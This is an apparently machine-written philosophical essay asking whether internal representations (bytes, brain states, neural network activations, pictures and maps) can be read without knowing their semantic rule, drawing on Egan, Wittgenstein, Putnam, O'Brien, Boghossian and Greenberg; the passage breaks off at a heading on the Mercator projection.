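# Whether internal representations can be read without knowing their code

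## What a transparent representation would be

A representation is something that stands for something else, such as a road sign, a portrait, a memory of a street or a pattern of activity in a computer. Philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the meaning, such as ink marks, a firing pattern in a brain or a list of numbers inside a neural network. The content is what the vehicle is about, or what it presents as true. People who study brains and neural networks can record the vehicles directly, but they have to work out the contents.

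Some vehicles seem to show what they represent without the viewer having to learn a code. A portrait appears to show its sitter to anyone who looks, whereas a reader has to know the script to understand a written word. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether any vehicle is really transparent in this way, and the question now matters in practice. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how trained neural networks work by finding the mechanisms inside them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), one major hope for the field is that it will help to detect unsafe processing that a model's behaviour does not reveal. Detecting it depends on correctly identifying what the model's internal states represent.

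### One byte, several numbers

Computers store numbers as strings of 0s and 1s, and eight of these digits make a byte. Engineers have devised several codes for turning a byte into a number, and they give different numbers for the byte 10000001.

| Code | What the leftmost 1 contributes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 128 | 128 + 1 = 129 |
| Two's complement | −128 | −128 + 1 = −127 |
| Ones' complement | −127 | −127 + 1 = −126 |
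| Sign-and-magnitude | a minus sign | −1 |

The byte is the vehicle, the number is its content, and the semantic rule maps the byte to the number. Nothing in the byte determines which rule applies. *Signed Binary Integers*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Systems*, describes the leftmost bit as marking the sign "by convention". A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, when another would have served as well. The alternatives to two's complement were not quite as good, since it won partly because it needs simpler circuits, but they worked. IBM's 7090 used sign-and-magnitude, and the PDP-1 used ones' complement.

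Format, as distinct from the semantic rule, is the way a system of vehicles is organised. It determines which differences between the vehicles matter and which operations can use them. In a byte, the position of each 1 matters, but the exact voltage that stores it does not. A format that suits the machine may not suit a person trying to read it. In the 1960s, programmers often traced faults by reading printouts of raw memory. Sign-and-magnitude made this easier because small numbers contained few 1s, but two's complement suited the hardware better.

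Observing what a machine does with a byte reveals more about its code than looking at the byte alone. Suppose a properly working adder takes in 10000001 and 00000001 and puts out 10000010. This is correct in unsigned code (129 + 1 = 130), two's complement (−127 + 1 = −126) and ones' complement (−126 + 1 = −125). It rules out only sign-and-magnitude, where it would mean −1 + 1 = −2. A sum that carries a 1 past the left end would show whether the code is ones' complement, because a ones' complement adder has to add that 1 back in at the right. Addition can't distinguish unsigned code from two's complement, since the same circuit adds in both. An observer would need to look at another operation, such as whether the machine ranks 10000001 above or below 00000001.

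### Two mappings

Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses an adder to show where the vehicle ends and the content begins. A physical system computes addition, on her account, when there is a mapping from its physical states to numbers such that states related as cause and effect line up as addends and sum. She draws this as two mappings, one on top of the other. A realisation function, *f*<sub>R</sub>, groups physical states into vehicles. For a byte in memory, it might count every voltage above a threshold as a 1 and every lower voltage as a 0. An interpretation function, *f*<sub>I</sub>, then assigns contents to the vehicles. If the physical states *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> together cause *p*<sub>3</sub>, the device adds when, across its working range,

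*f*<sub>I</sub>(*f*<sub>R</sub>(*p*<sub>3</sub>)) = *f*<sub>I</sub>(*f*<sub>R</sub>(*p*<sub>1</sub>)) + *f*<sub>I</sub>(*f*<sub>R</sub>(*p*<sub>2</sub>)).

So the states that map to 2 and 3 cause the state that maps to 5.

Each mapping can change without the other. In the table above, the realisation function is fixed and the interpretation varies. An engineer could instead change the realisation function by counting high voltages as 0s and low ones as 1s. The same memory cells, with their voltages unchanged, would then hold 01111110, which is 126 in all four codes.

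Oron Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes a gate with two inputs and one output, whose output voltage is high whenever at least one input is high. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir argues that the right labelling depends on what the gate is connected to. If it is connected to touch sensors on a robot arm, OR explains how the arm moves when high voltages indicate pressure, and AND explains it when low voltages do. The gate is physically identical in both arms, so at least some of the facts that determine whether it computes OR or AND must lie outside it.

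### Transparent to whom?

The phrase "cognitively transparent" has no settled definition, but a strict one makes the question answerable. Under this definition, a vehicle is cognitively transparent to a reader who can tell its content from the vehicle alone, without knowing the semantic rule. In Egan's terms, the reader would arrive at the output of the interpretation function without having the function.

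A representation can be easy to read without being transparent. A literate English speaker reads the word "cat" at a glance and can hardly avoid doing so, but she is using a rule that she learned at school and no longer notices. The definition of transparency also has to mention a reader, because readers differ in what they can extract. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", compares the signals in a person's retina to an encrypted file. The file could be said to represent its original contents only for those who hold the key and have the means to use it. Similarly, a retina might represent the identity of objects for its owner, whose brain can do the decoding, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power.

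Three different things can count as the reader. One is the consumer, a part of the same system that responds to the vehicle and uses it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with tree rings, which an onlooker can use to tell a tree's age but which nothing in the tree reads. A byte in a working computer does have consumers, such as the adder. The adder's wiring makes it respond to 10000001 in a way that suits −127, without the adder knowing that the byte means −127. If it first had to look up the rule in another representation, something would have to read that one too, and so on. There is also a second reason not to treat the consumer as a reader who has discovered the content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes a common thread in the philosophy of representation, that internal vehicles often have their meaning by virtue of the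 causal role they play in a larger system. If so, the consumer's response may be part of what gives the vehicle its content, and then it can't also be the discovery of that content.

Someone who sees a cab coming has a thought about a cab. She does not inspect a firing pattern and conclude that it means "cab", and most people never observe one of their own neural vehicles. Philosophers also use "transparency" in a different sense, to ask whether a thinker can know by introspection alone that she is thinking of a thing under the same "mode of presentation" as before, meaning roughly the same way of having it in mind. *The transparency of mental vehicles* (2023) argues that this kind of transparency is threatened if modes of presentation are themselves vehicles, such as mental files. A person could then be wrong about whether she has used one file or two, so even the thinker may have no privileged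 view of her own vehicles.

The inspector is someone outside the system who tries to say what its vehicles represent, such as a neuroscientist with electrodes, an engineer with a memory printout, or a researcher with a copy of a language model. Transparency would be most useful to the inspector, who has neither the consumer's wiring nor the thinker's point of view. We can easily credit the inspector with the access that the consumer or thinker has. But the fact that a brain uses a pattern without effort gives us no reason to think that an outsider could see what the pattern means.

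### What an inspector may need to know

The inspector first needs to know which physical differences count. Engineers document this for digital devices, but no such documentation exists for brains. Mace and Roskies write in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that vehicles "do not come pre-packaged". An experimenter may first suppose that a cell's firing rate carries the content, and later decide that the timing of the spikes does, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. On Mace and Roskies's account, researchers rarely identify the vehicle beforehand. They look for neural signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue, provisionally treat that thing as the content, and then revise vehicle and content together.

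Reading a representation also requires the semantic rule. In the byte example, an inspector who has correctly identified all eight bits still can't tell from them which of four numbers the byte represents.

Even knowing the right number may not be enough to know what a state represents. If the byte is in two's complement and stands for −127, that number could be a temperature, a bank balance or a position to the left of some origin. Egan distinguishes a state's mathematical content, here a number, from its cognitive content, which concerns things like edges, limbs and prey. To assign cognitive content, an inspector has to know what the system deals with in the world. For example, Egan says that interpreting a set of states as representing stock prices is justified only if the states follow the market, which, barring a miracle, they will do only if they are causally connected to market prices.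 *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) extends the point to language using externalism, the view that a speaker's surroundings and community help to fix what her words mean. Someone could know everything about a speaker's computational architecture and fall far short of knowing what she is saying, because its meaning also depends on how other people use the words.

An inspector may not be able to collect these kinds of knowledge one at a time. In Mace and Roskies's account, a guess about content guides the search for the vehicle. In Shagrir's example, what the voltages indicate about the arm's surroundings helps settle which logical function the gate computes.

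Philosophers also disagree about what makes a content assignment correct. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates what a state represents (this neuron represents edges) from what makes that so (its causal connections with edges). An inspector mainly wants to know what a state represents, but needs some view on what makes it so to know what evidence to collect. Many theories appeal to the information a state carries, to the use the system makes of it, or to both. Teleosemantic theories look to biological function. Egan thinks that none of these natural relations picks out a single content. For example, the state that triggers a frog's tongue could be taken to represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing, and teleosemanticists have at various times defended all three. Egan thinks the choice depends on whether the scientist wants to explain the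 frog's place in its environment or the workings of its eye. In her *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarises her 2025 book, she adds that the same kind of state might have had a different content, or none.

The standard objection to Egan's view, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also raises, is that it explains what a state represents for scientists rather than for the animal. This is a serious problem, but Egan's view and its teleosemantic rivals have similar implications for transparency. If Egan is right, a vehicle has no cognitive content of its own for an inspector to see. If the teleosemanticists are right, it does have such content, but the content depends on a function, often a matter of history, that inspecting the vehicle would not reveal. Theories that ground content in a match of structure, as between a map and its territory, leave more room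 for an inspector to learn something from the vehicles themselves.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that content can arise through learning and design as well as evolution, provided that the internal states reliably help guide successful behaviour. This would answer the worry that, on some of these theories, a neural network's states lack content because the network has no evolutionary past. If the paper is right, someone inspecting a network would want to know what it was trained to do and on what data.

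### Activations, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the results. The new list goes on to the next layer. The numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input are its activations. In a language model, each word or fragment of a word in the text has its own list at each layer, often thousands of numbers long.

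A list of two numbers marks a point on graph paper, and a list of thousands marks a point in a space with thousands of axes, called activation space. The geometry is much the same in both. A direction in activation space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the products. For example, the activation (3, 1) lies 2.6 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), because 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

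Directions matter because they may be the vehicles. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units might encode attributes such as red or a vertical edge. Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suspect networks spread these attributes across many units, as directions almost at right angles to one another. Researchers usually call these directions "features", which is misleading because the word sometimes means the direction, which is a vehicle, and sometimes the redness, which is a content.

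A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from activations. Neuroscientists call the same tool a decoder. To find out whether a layer distinguishes French from English, a researcher could run a thousand labelled sentences through the network, fit a probe to the recorded activations and labels, and test it on new sentences. The most common kind of probe is linear, which for a yes-or-no question means that it finds one direction and a cut-off point along it. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about the language in a form that a simple model can extract. But because the researcher supplied the labels, the probe tests for a property she already had in mind. The network may also not use the information, since, as Baker and colleagues stress, a state can hold relevant information in an easily decodable form and still play no part in what the system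 does.

An intervention addresses that last worry by changing an internal state and observing the effects downstream. Researchers can delete part of an activation (ablation), replace it with one recorded from a different input (patching), or push it along a chosen direction (steering). If a push along the supposed French direction makes the model switch from English to French, later layers respond to that direction in a way that fits the label. This doesn't show that the label is exactly right. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to moving dark spots and drives the strike at prey, but, as Baker and colleagues point out, they still disagree about what its activity represents.

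## The argument that no vehicle interprets itself

To prevent misreading of the byte 10000001, an engineer could store a label next to it, such as the letter T for "two's complement". But computers store letters as bytes too. In ASCII, a common code for text, T is 01010100, which a program expecting a number would read as 84. The label helps only a reader who already knows that it is text and which code it uses. A second label could supply that information, but it would need decoding as well.

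Philosophers have turned this difficulty into a general argument. If every vehicle depends on another vehicle for its meaning, it seems that nothing could mean anything. Thoughts plainly mean things, so the argument must go wrong somewhere, and theories of content differ about where. The inspector also wants to know whether any of these theories would let her find the content in the vehicle itself.

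### The regress, step by step

Gerard O'Brien, in *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux* (2015), gives a compact version of the argument, with a reference to the philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt. He begins with convention. To understand a word, a person has to apply a rule that links the word to its object, and a psychologist would explain how she does this by appeal to representations in her head. If those representations also had their meanings by convention, she would need more rules to interpret them, and more representations to apply the rules. For vehicles in general, the argument goes like this:

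1. A vehicle has content only if something interprets it.
2. To interpret a vehicle is to form a further representation of what it stands for.
3. This further representation has a vehicle of its own, distinct from the first.
4. By step 1, the second vehicle has content only if something interprets it too.
5. By steps 2 and 3, that takes a third vehicle, which needs a fourth, and so on without end.
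6. No finite system can complete an endless series of interpretations, so no vehicle ever has content.

Steps 1 to 3 are the premises, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them. Step 3 includes the word "distinct" because a vehicle that interpreted itself would end the series. The engineer's label shows why such a vehicle is hard to make. She could extend the label to read "this is ASCII text", but only someone already treating it as ASCII text could read the addition.

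The regress isn't a problem for public signs, because the drivers who interpret a road sign have thoughts that already have content. It becomes a problem for the vehicles of those thoughts, because there is no further thinker to interpret them. An inspector, like the driver, already has meaningful thoughts, so the regress doesn't show that she must fail. It suggests only that the rule she needs to interpret the vehicle has to come from somewhere else.

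### An old man and an ant

Even pictures, which seem the most likely vehicles to carry their own interpretation, may be open to more than one. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick. He asks whether it might have looked the same if the man had been sliding downhill in that position, and suggests that a Martian might describe it that way.

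An artist could add an arrow pointing uphill, but viewers would have to know how to interpret the arrow. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about the word "cube". Suppose someone hears the word, pictures a drawing of a cube, and then points to a triangular prism and calls it a cube. Wittgenstein says we can easily imagine a "method of projection", a way of matching drawings to objects, under which the drawing fits the prism, even though it seems not to. Even if the right method also came to mind, say as a diagram of two cubes joined by lines, someone could apply that diagram in different ways too.

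Wittgenstein grants that the drawing of the cube suggests one use, and that people generally use it that way. He considers saying that we are under a psychological compulsion to do so, "not a logical" one. Nearly everyone sees the old man as climbing, and a theory of pictures should explain why. But how easily people see him that way depends on the people as well as on the marks on the paper.

Wittgenstein then turns to rules. A teacher tries to get a pupil to write the numbers in order, but the pupil writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. The teacher can underline figures or set them out in columns, but whether any explanation works depends on how the pupil reacts to it. Wittgenstein says that even if the pupil begins to get the series right, we can't state how far he must continue it before we may say he has mastered the system. Similarly, an inspector who has watched a machine give a hundred correct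 sums has good evidence that it adds, but the sums don't logically exclude a rule that departs from addition later on.

Hilary Putnam's *Brains in a vat* opens with an ant crawling across sand that happens to trace a line resembling a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thinks most people would agree, after a little reflection, that the ant has not drawn Churchill. It has never seen him or a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict him. We can see the line as a picture of Churchill, but it is not "in itself" a representation of him.

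This case is awkward for anyone who hopes to recognise a representation's content by looking at it. A person who knows Churchill's face would see him vividly in the line and be confident that it depicts him, even though it represents nothing.

The example shows less clearly what the line lacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, Putnam relies on a causal constraint, under which a term refers to an object only if it is causally connected to that object in an appropriate way. But the ant lacks both an intention to depict Churchill and a causal link to him, so the example doesn't show which of them matters. In *Brains in a Vat*, Kirk Ludwig argues that the causal theory, together with other assumptions Putnam makes, implies that we can't know what we mean or think, and that repairing this fault undermines Putnam's argument for the theory. Even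 if the causal theory is wrong, the example still shows that looking like Churchill is not enough to represent him.

### Resemblance with an interpreter added

Resemblance theories of mental content hold that mental vehicles represent things by resembling them. If resemblance were enough, a vehicle would have content whether or not anything interpreted it, and step 1 would be false.

The usual objections to explaining representation as resemblance come from a passage in Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art*, which O'Brien quotes in *How Does Mind Matter?* (2015). Everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves. Resemblance is also symmetric. The Duke of Wellington resembles a painting of him as much as it resembles him, but he doesn't represent the painting. And many things closely resemble each other without representing each other, such as cars from the same assembly line.

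O'Brien agrees that resemblance alone can't make anything a representation. His theory, developed partly with Jon Opie, follows Von Eckardt and, before her, the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in treating representation as a three-way relation among a vehicle, an object and an interpretation. On this view the *Mona Lisa* isn't about anything on its own. It represents because it makes viewers think of a dark-haired woman with an enigmatic smile, which it does partly because they recognise a likeness. This answers Goodman's objections because the interpretation supplies the direction that resemblance lacks. People who look at the painting of the duke think of the duke, but people who met the duke didn't take him to stand for a painting.

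O'Brien accepts step 1 but denies step 2, at least for mental vehicles. A thought about an object changes how a person is disposed to behave towards it, and he proposes that a mental vehicle can change those dispositions directly, without first producing another representation. In his theory, the dispositions stop the regress, while resemblance explains how a vehicle comes to produce dispositions that suit its object.

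O'Brien illustrates this with a thermostat, an example he takes from Fred Dretske. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, and at a set temperature it closes a circuit and lights the furnace. Dretske says the manufacturer gave the strip this job because of what it indicates about the temperature. O'Brien thinks instead that the strip can control the furnace because its curvature matches the temperature in an orderly way. The furnace would still come on at the right times if the curvature tracked the temperature without being caused by it, but not if the strip warmed and cooled without changing shape.

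The match is between two sets of relations, since a greater change in temperature goes with a greater change in curvature. O'Brien calls this second-order resemblance. It is one kind of structural correspondence, which is a match between relations among vehicles and relations among the things they represent. It lets him answer Robert Cummins's objection that a brain contains nothing red and round to resemble a red ball. A set of brain states could reproduce the relations among colours without being coloured.

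Even so, resemblance is unlikely to account for all content. *Anxiety about the internal*, a post on the Brains blog, objects that similarity, even second-order similarity, comes in degrees, so it can't set the conditions under which a belief is true or false. This seems a stronger objection to resemblance theories of belief than to resemblance theories of maps and thermostats, which can be more or less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* lists older objections to theories that the mind works only with images and sensations. For example, images lack the generality of concepts and are poorly suited to expressing logical concepts such as "not".

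Cummins, in *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), describes a scholastic theory of representation by resemblance, on which a mind that perceives a red ball itself becomes red and round. He illustrates it with a drawing of Aristotle thinking of a cat with a ball. A theorist can "just see" which part of the thought represents the cat. The thinker can't, as Berkeley and Hume pointed out, though Cummins regards this as an epistemological problem at most. But the theorist sees the thought and the cat side by side, and he already knows how to read drawings. An inspector who finds a metal strip without its thermostat or room has only one side of the comparison. She can see that the strip bends by degrees, but so many things vary by degrees that this resemblance doesn't tell her which one the strip represents.

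### Use without a further reader

Other philosophers reject step 2 without relying on resemblance. O'Brien quotes Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1982 that vehicles are by themselves "quite inert as information bearers" and bear information only when they have roles in larger systems. Such a role need not involve understanding. People sometimes picture the parts of a mind as homunculi, little people who read the messages that other parts send. If each homunculus has to understand its messages as a whole person would, the regress returns. An idea associated with Dennett is to make the homunculi simpler and simpler, until the last of them do jobs that a machine could do. An adder is about as simple as a homunculus can get, and it works without any understanding of what its bytes mean.

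Ruth Millikan's theory puts more weight on history. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to flowers. As Cummins explains, the orientation of a dance covaries no better with the location of flowers than with many things the dance doesn't represent, such as the absence of an insecticide cloud in that direction. There may also often be no flowers where the dance points. On Millikan's account, the dance still means that there are flowers over there, because the occasions when other bees did find flowers explain why the dance and their response to it have persisted. The other bees only have to fly in the right direction, without first working out what the dance means.

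This is the most convincing way to stop the regress for the consumer, because it describes what simple consumers visibly do. It helps the inspector much less. The series of interpretations ends with an event in the system, such as a bee flying off or a circuit closing, and not with a gloss on the vehicle that she could write down. With only a film of the dancing bee, she would have the vehicle but no way to tell its content. She would learn a good deal by following the bees that watched the dance to the flowers, but she would be inferring it from what the whole system does. If Millikan is right, she would also need to know which outcomes had kept the dance going over many generations.

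O'Brien has a different objection to theories on which behavioural dispositions determine what a vehicle represents. On such theories, he argues, content is a product of a creature's cognition and can't help cause its behaviour. Dennett accepts this consequence, but O'Brien doesn't. This is his main reason for bringing back resemblance, which he thinks we need to explain how vehicles give rise to the dispositions at all. Anne-Kathrin Koch replied that if dispositions already capture what it is for a state to be about something, they solve the problem by themselves and don't support resemblance.

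O'Brien's answer works well for the thermostat, where the strip has to bend in step with the temperature for the device to do its job. It's less clear that the answer generalises. A fire alarm can work with a two-position switch, and two positions have very little structure for anything to resemble. This matters to the inspector because, if Koch is right, the internal structure of a set of vehicles is at best indirect evidence of content.

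Egan's deflationary view avoids the regress differently. According to Mace and Roskies, she denies that there is any substantive representation relation. The regress assumes that a vehicle's content requires something to happen inside the system. If scientists assign the content, as Egan holds, nothing in the system has to interpret the vehicle to give it content.

### Content that comes with conscious thought

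Some philosophers think that conscious thoughts need no interpreter. On their view, usually called phenomenal intentionality, thinking a particular thought feels a certain way, just as tasting coffee does, and how it feels determines at least part of what the thought is about. If this view is correct, step 1 is false of conscious thoughts, because they have content simply by being the experiences they are.

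Its supporters disagree about how much content a thought gets in this way. Twin Earth illustrates the difference. It is an imaginary planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a different substance, which the inhabitants also call "water" and philosophers call "twater". A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could each look at a lake and think "there is water in that lake" while having exactly the same experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Terence Horgan and John Tienson think phenomenal character determines only the "narrow" content, which the two women would share. Their thoughts would differ in "broad" content, which depends on relations to things outside them, because one is thinking about water and the other about twater. Katalin Farkas and David Pitt hold that the only conceptual content is the kind phenomenal character determines,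 and they treat reference separately. Charles Siewert agrees that thinking has a felt character of its own, but denies that it helps to determine content.

Earlier theories identified narrow content with, for example, a thought's role inside the head, and critics asked how such content could be about anything outside the head. Uriah Kriegel, whose later work the encyclopedia cites on the phenomenal view, made this objection in a passage O'Brien quotes: "what one thinks about is not a role or a function, but a fruit". The fruit was an apple, and a felt character isn't an apple either, so supporters of phenomenal intentionality owe a similar explanation. The encyclopedia lists other unsolved problems. Unconscious thoughts would seem to need an unconscious phenomenology. Words like "I" and "here" are also difficult, since two people might feel exactly the same when each thinks "I am hungry",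 yet each is thinking about a different person. Names raise a similar problem.

Introspection may not be a good model for reading vehicles. Michael Tye and others point out that when we try to attend to an experience of a blue sky, we seem to "see through it" to the sky. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, and Tye uses it to argue that blueness is a property the experience represents the sky as having, not a property of the experience itself. If he is right, a person who introspects learns about the sky without encountering the vehicle at all, whereas an inspector needs to examine the vehicle and read its content from it.

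Even if the phenomenal view is right and conscious thoughts have some content without any interpretation, that content would be directly available to the thinker, not to a neuroscientist whose electrodes record voltages. To work out from the voltages what the thought is like for the person having it, the neuroscientist would need to know which brain states go with which experiences, and that is in effect another semantic rule.

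### Telling that two thoughts share a content

If anyone can read a vehicle without a key, it should be the person whose vehicle it is. Paul Boghossian has defended a similar-sounding but narrower claim about what thinkers know of their own thoughts. As he restates it in *The transparency of mental content revisited* (Boghossian, 2010), if two of a person's thoughts have the same content, she must be able to know this without relying on outer experience, and likewise if their contents differ.

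Both parts face a problem if the outside world helps determine what thoughts mean. Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* borrows an example from Saul Kripke about Ignace Paderewski, who was both a famous pianist and prime minister of Poland. A man hears Paderewski play and decides he is a great pianist. Later he hears Prime Minister Paderewski at a rally and, assuming that no politician could be a great musician, concludes that this Paderewski is not a great pianist. If a name means just the person it refers to, the man has used the same concept twice and contradicted himself, and he could reflect for years without noticing.

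The second part fails in a case that Tyler Burge devised. Someone moves a man from Earth to Twin Earth without his knowledge. He stays there long enough for his new "water" thoughts to be about twater, while his memories of Earth are still about water. He then reasons that whoever floats on water gets wet, that Pavarotti once floated on water, and so that Pavarotti once got wet. The argument is invalid because his first premise is about twater and his second is about water, but he could not discover this by introspection.

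Neither man seems irrational. They lack information about the world, and Boghossian thinks that we should keep this failing separate from mishandling the information one has. We can't, he argues, if a rational person may need to investigate the world to discover a simple contradiction among her own thoughts. Other philosophers resist at different points:

- Tye argued in 1998 that the traveller's new concept replaces his old one, so that he never has two to confuse.
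- Burge replied that he does have both, but that memory carries a single concept through the whole piece of reasoning.
- Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria have suggested that the traveller is not fully rational, and that rationality is partly a matter of luck.
- Mark Sainsbury and Tye, in a book of 2012, say that a rational person can contradict herself if she reasonably believes that she hasn't.

Even if Boghossian wins this argument, it doesn't follow that anyone can read a vehicle. Knowing that two representations share a content is different from knowing what the content is. A tourist in Helsinki who sees a notice in Finnish and Swedish can guess that both halves give the same instruction without knowing either language. Conversely, the man in Kripke's example can say what he thinks about the pianist and about the prime minister, but he doesn't know that they are the same person.

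Boghossian's principle is also partly a rule for counting thoughts. Following Gottlob Frege, he holds that if we know a rational person treats two of her thoughts as consistent, we should count them so that they don't contradict each other. We use her rationality to decide how many concepts she has, and she doesn't have to inspect anything. When Robert Stalnaker objected that we shouldn't think of access to our thoughts as access to an internal vehicle, Boghossian replied that he didn't need word-like vehicles. He needs a thinker to be aware that she is having a thought, and that thought has some definite content whether or not anyone ascribes it to her.

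The situation is different if concepts, or the modes of presentation that many philosophers use to explain them, are vehicles, a possibility Michael Murez considers in *The transparency of mental vehicles*. Some philosophers suppose that the mind keeps a file for each thing it has information about, so that the man in Kripke's example has two files on Paderewski. Murez argues that anyone who identifies modes of presentation with such files should treat them as real structures that cognitive science can study. If they are real structures, a thinker could miscount her own files.

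This threat comes from facts about the thinker's own machinery, so it would remain even if the outside world made no difference to content. Murez still doesn't give up on transparency. He suggests that it need not require introspective access, and that we might treat it as an open empirical hypothesis instead of a principle for deciding which files are the same. *Indexicality, transparency, and mental files* (2014) is more critical of transparency, and claims there are counterexamples to the transparent mental files François Recanati has proposed.

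Murez's version may be more useful for the question of reading vehicles. Boghossian's cases depend on what counts as the same content, whereas Murez asks whether thinkers can keep track of their own vehicles, and an experiment could provide evidence on that. But a person who tracked her files perfectly would learn from this only when she was using the same file again, not what any file was about.

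### Where the argument stops and observation starts

Cummins distinguishes two problems that the regress argument makes easy to confuse. Scientists want to know which states of a nervous system serve as representations, and what part they play in mental processes. Philosophers of science want to know what it is for anything to be a representation. The regress argument and the replies to it are about the philosophers' problem. Cummins also separates the question of why something has any meaning at all from the question of why it has the particular meaning it has. Someone who accepts that use stops the regress can explain why the bees' dance has any meaning at all, but still has to study bees to explain why it has the particular meaning it has.

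The argument also doesn't show where interpretation stops in a given system. Step 2 can't be true of every vehicle, but it may be true of many. When a computer opens an image file, the program often reads a tag at the start that identifies the file's format, and uses it to choose how to decode the rest. The program is interpreting one representation by means of another, and this may go through several stages before some circuit just responds to the voltages it receives. Brains may have stages like this too, or they may have almost none. The regress argument implies only that the stages must end, so finding out how many there are requires examining the system.

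The argument also doesn't show how often an inspector would be wrong. Wittgenstein's Martian reading of the old man is possible, but most people who know something about hills, walking sticks and artists would think it very unlikely. An inspector may have similar background knowledge about a brain's surroundings or a network's training data. If she has enough, she might narrow the readings of a state to one or two serious candidates, but otherwise she might confidently settle on a wrong one, like a visitor to Putnam's beach who takes the line in the sand for a picture of Churchill.

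## How words, pictures and maps depend on rules of reading

People reading a public sign rely partly on knowing what kind of sign it is. In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman considers a wavy line that could be either a heartbeat trace or a drawing of a mountain. Someone reading the trace looks at the line's height at each point and ignores its thickness. In the drawing, a thicker stroke might mean a nearer ridge, and shading might mean that a slope lies in shadow. Since the marks are the same in both cases, a viewer has to know the format to tell whether thickness means anything.

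She also needs the semantic rule, which for the trace specifies that height stands for voltage, and on what scale. Philosophers who have tried to explain how pictures and maps get their contents have ended up writing semantic rules for them too, even though she seems to need less knowledge to read the drawing. Many people would say she needs less because a picture simply looks like what it shows.

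### Two ways to read a dial

Gabriel Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, distinguishes symbolic signs, such as words, from iconic ones, such as maps and pictures, by the kind of rule that gives them their content. His main example is a dial with five settings, which one person uses to tell another how many gallons of water are in a tank. The two people could agree on either of two systems for reading the dial.

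| Dial angle | System I | System S |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 gallons | 4 gallons |
| 45° | 1 gallon | 2 gallons |
| 90° | 2 gallons | 0 gallons |
| 135° | 3 gallons | 3 gallons |
| 180° | 4 gallons | 1 gallon |

The rule for System I is to divide the angle by 45. Greenberg calls this rule uniform, because one clause covers every sign, and sign-dependent, because the user works out the content from the sign's own form. The rule for System S is a list of five entries. Its pairs of angle and volume came from something like the roll of a die, so the user can't work out the volume from the angle. Greenberg calls System I iconic and System S symbolic, although both use the same dial to represent the same tank. These are the two ends of a spectrum, and he places cases like onomatopoeia and stylised drawing somewhere between them.

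The two systems differ in how much a user has to learn. Someone who can read 0° and 45° in System I can read 90° without further help, which the philosopher Flint Schier called "natural generativity". In System S, she would have to learn four of the five entries before she could work out the last by elimination.

But she has to learn something in both systems. A stranger who finds the dial at 45° can't tell whether the tank holds one gallon or two. It might hold three, because a backwards rule, with 0° for a full tank, would be just as uniform. When Greenberg calls iconic rules "natural", he means that they use general mathematical relations such as multiplication, which exist whether or not anyone uses them to communicate, but the people using the dial still have to pick one. If a stranger wrongly assumed System I, she would still get the right amount whenever the dial stood at 135°, so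 an occasional success wouldn't show that she had the right rule.

Many signs combine symbolic and iconic rules. On a seating chart, each name stands for a person by a symbolic rule, and the positions of the names show where people sit by an iconic rule. A visitor who knew it was a seating chart but couldn't read the script could still see that two people sit next to each other, though not who they are.

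### What is conventional in a map

In *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, Greenberg describes the colours and line styles explained in a map's legend as essentially arbitrary. If green means forest and brown means bare land, the mapmaker could have swapped them. The layout is less arbitrary, but Greenberg argues that philosophers have often misdescribed its rule, tending to assume that distances on a map are proportional to distances in the world. He asks us to imagine a hiker at landmark B choosing between walks to A and to C. A looks closer on the map, but a steep slope separates it from B, and the walk to C is shorter. The map is still accurate, he says, because it shows only where the landmarks lie as projected from above and doesn't specify their heights. So to read distances correctly, the hiker has to know the viewpoint and the method of projection.

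Blumson's chapter *Depiction and Composition* makes a related point about a theory of maps by Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi. In their theory, a region of the map works like a name for a region of the world, and a colour works like a predicate, so colouring a region blue is like saying that the place is under water. The theory also requires that if one map region is part of another, or connected to it, the places they stand for are related in the same way. Blumson objects that these constraints don't determine which region stands for which place. They require the regions for France and Italy to be connected, but they don't settle which regions those are. A theorist couldn't complete the theory by listing the pairs, because a map has infinitely many regions. A projection formula would complete it by assigning a place to every point on the map, but a reader can't tell from the marks which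 formula the mapmaker used.

The theory also includes a rule about what a colour's absence means. According to Casati and Varzi, a map that uses blue for ocean is false if any part of the world outside the blue region is ocean. Blumson, who has argued for dropping this condition, reports that Michael Rescorla defends it. A nautical chart and a tourist map that marks some of a city's cafés show why people might disagree. A sailor assumes that there is no water where the chart shows none, but few tourists would conclude that an unmarked street has no café.

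### The Mercator projection

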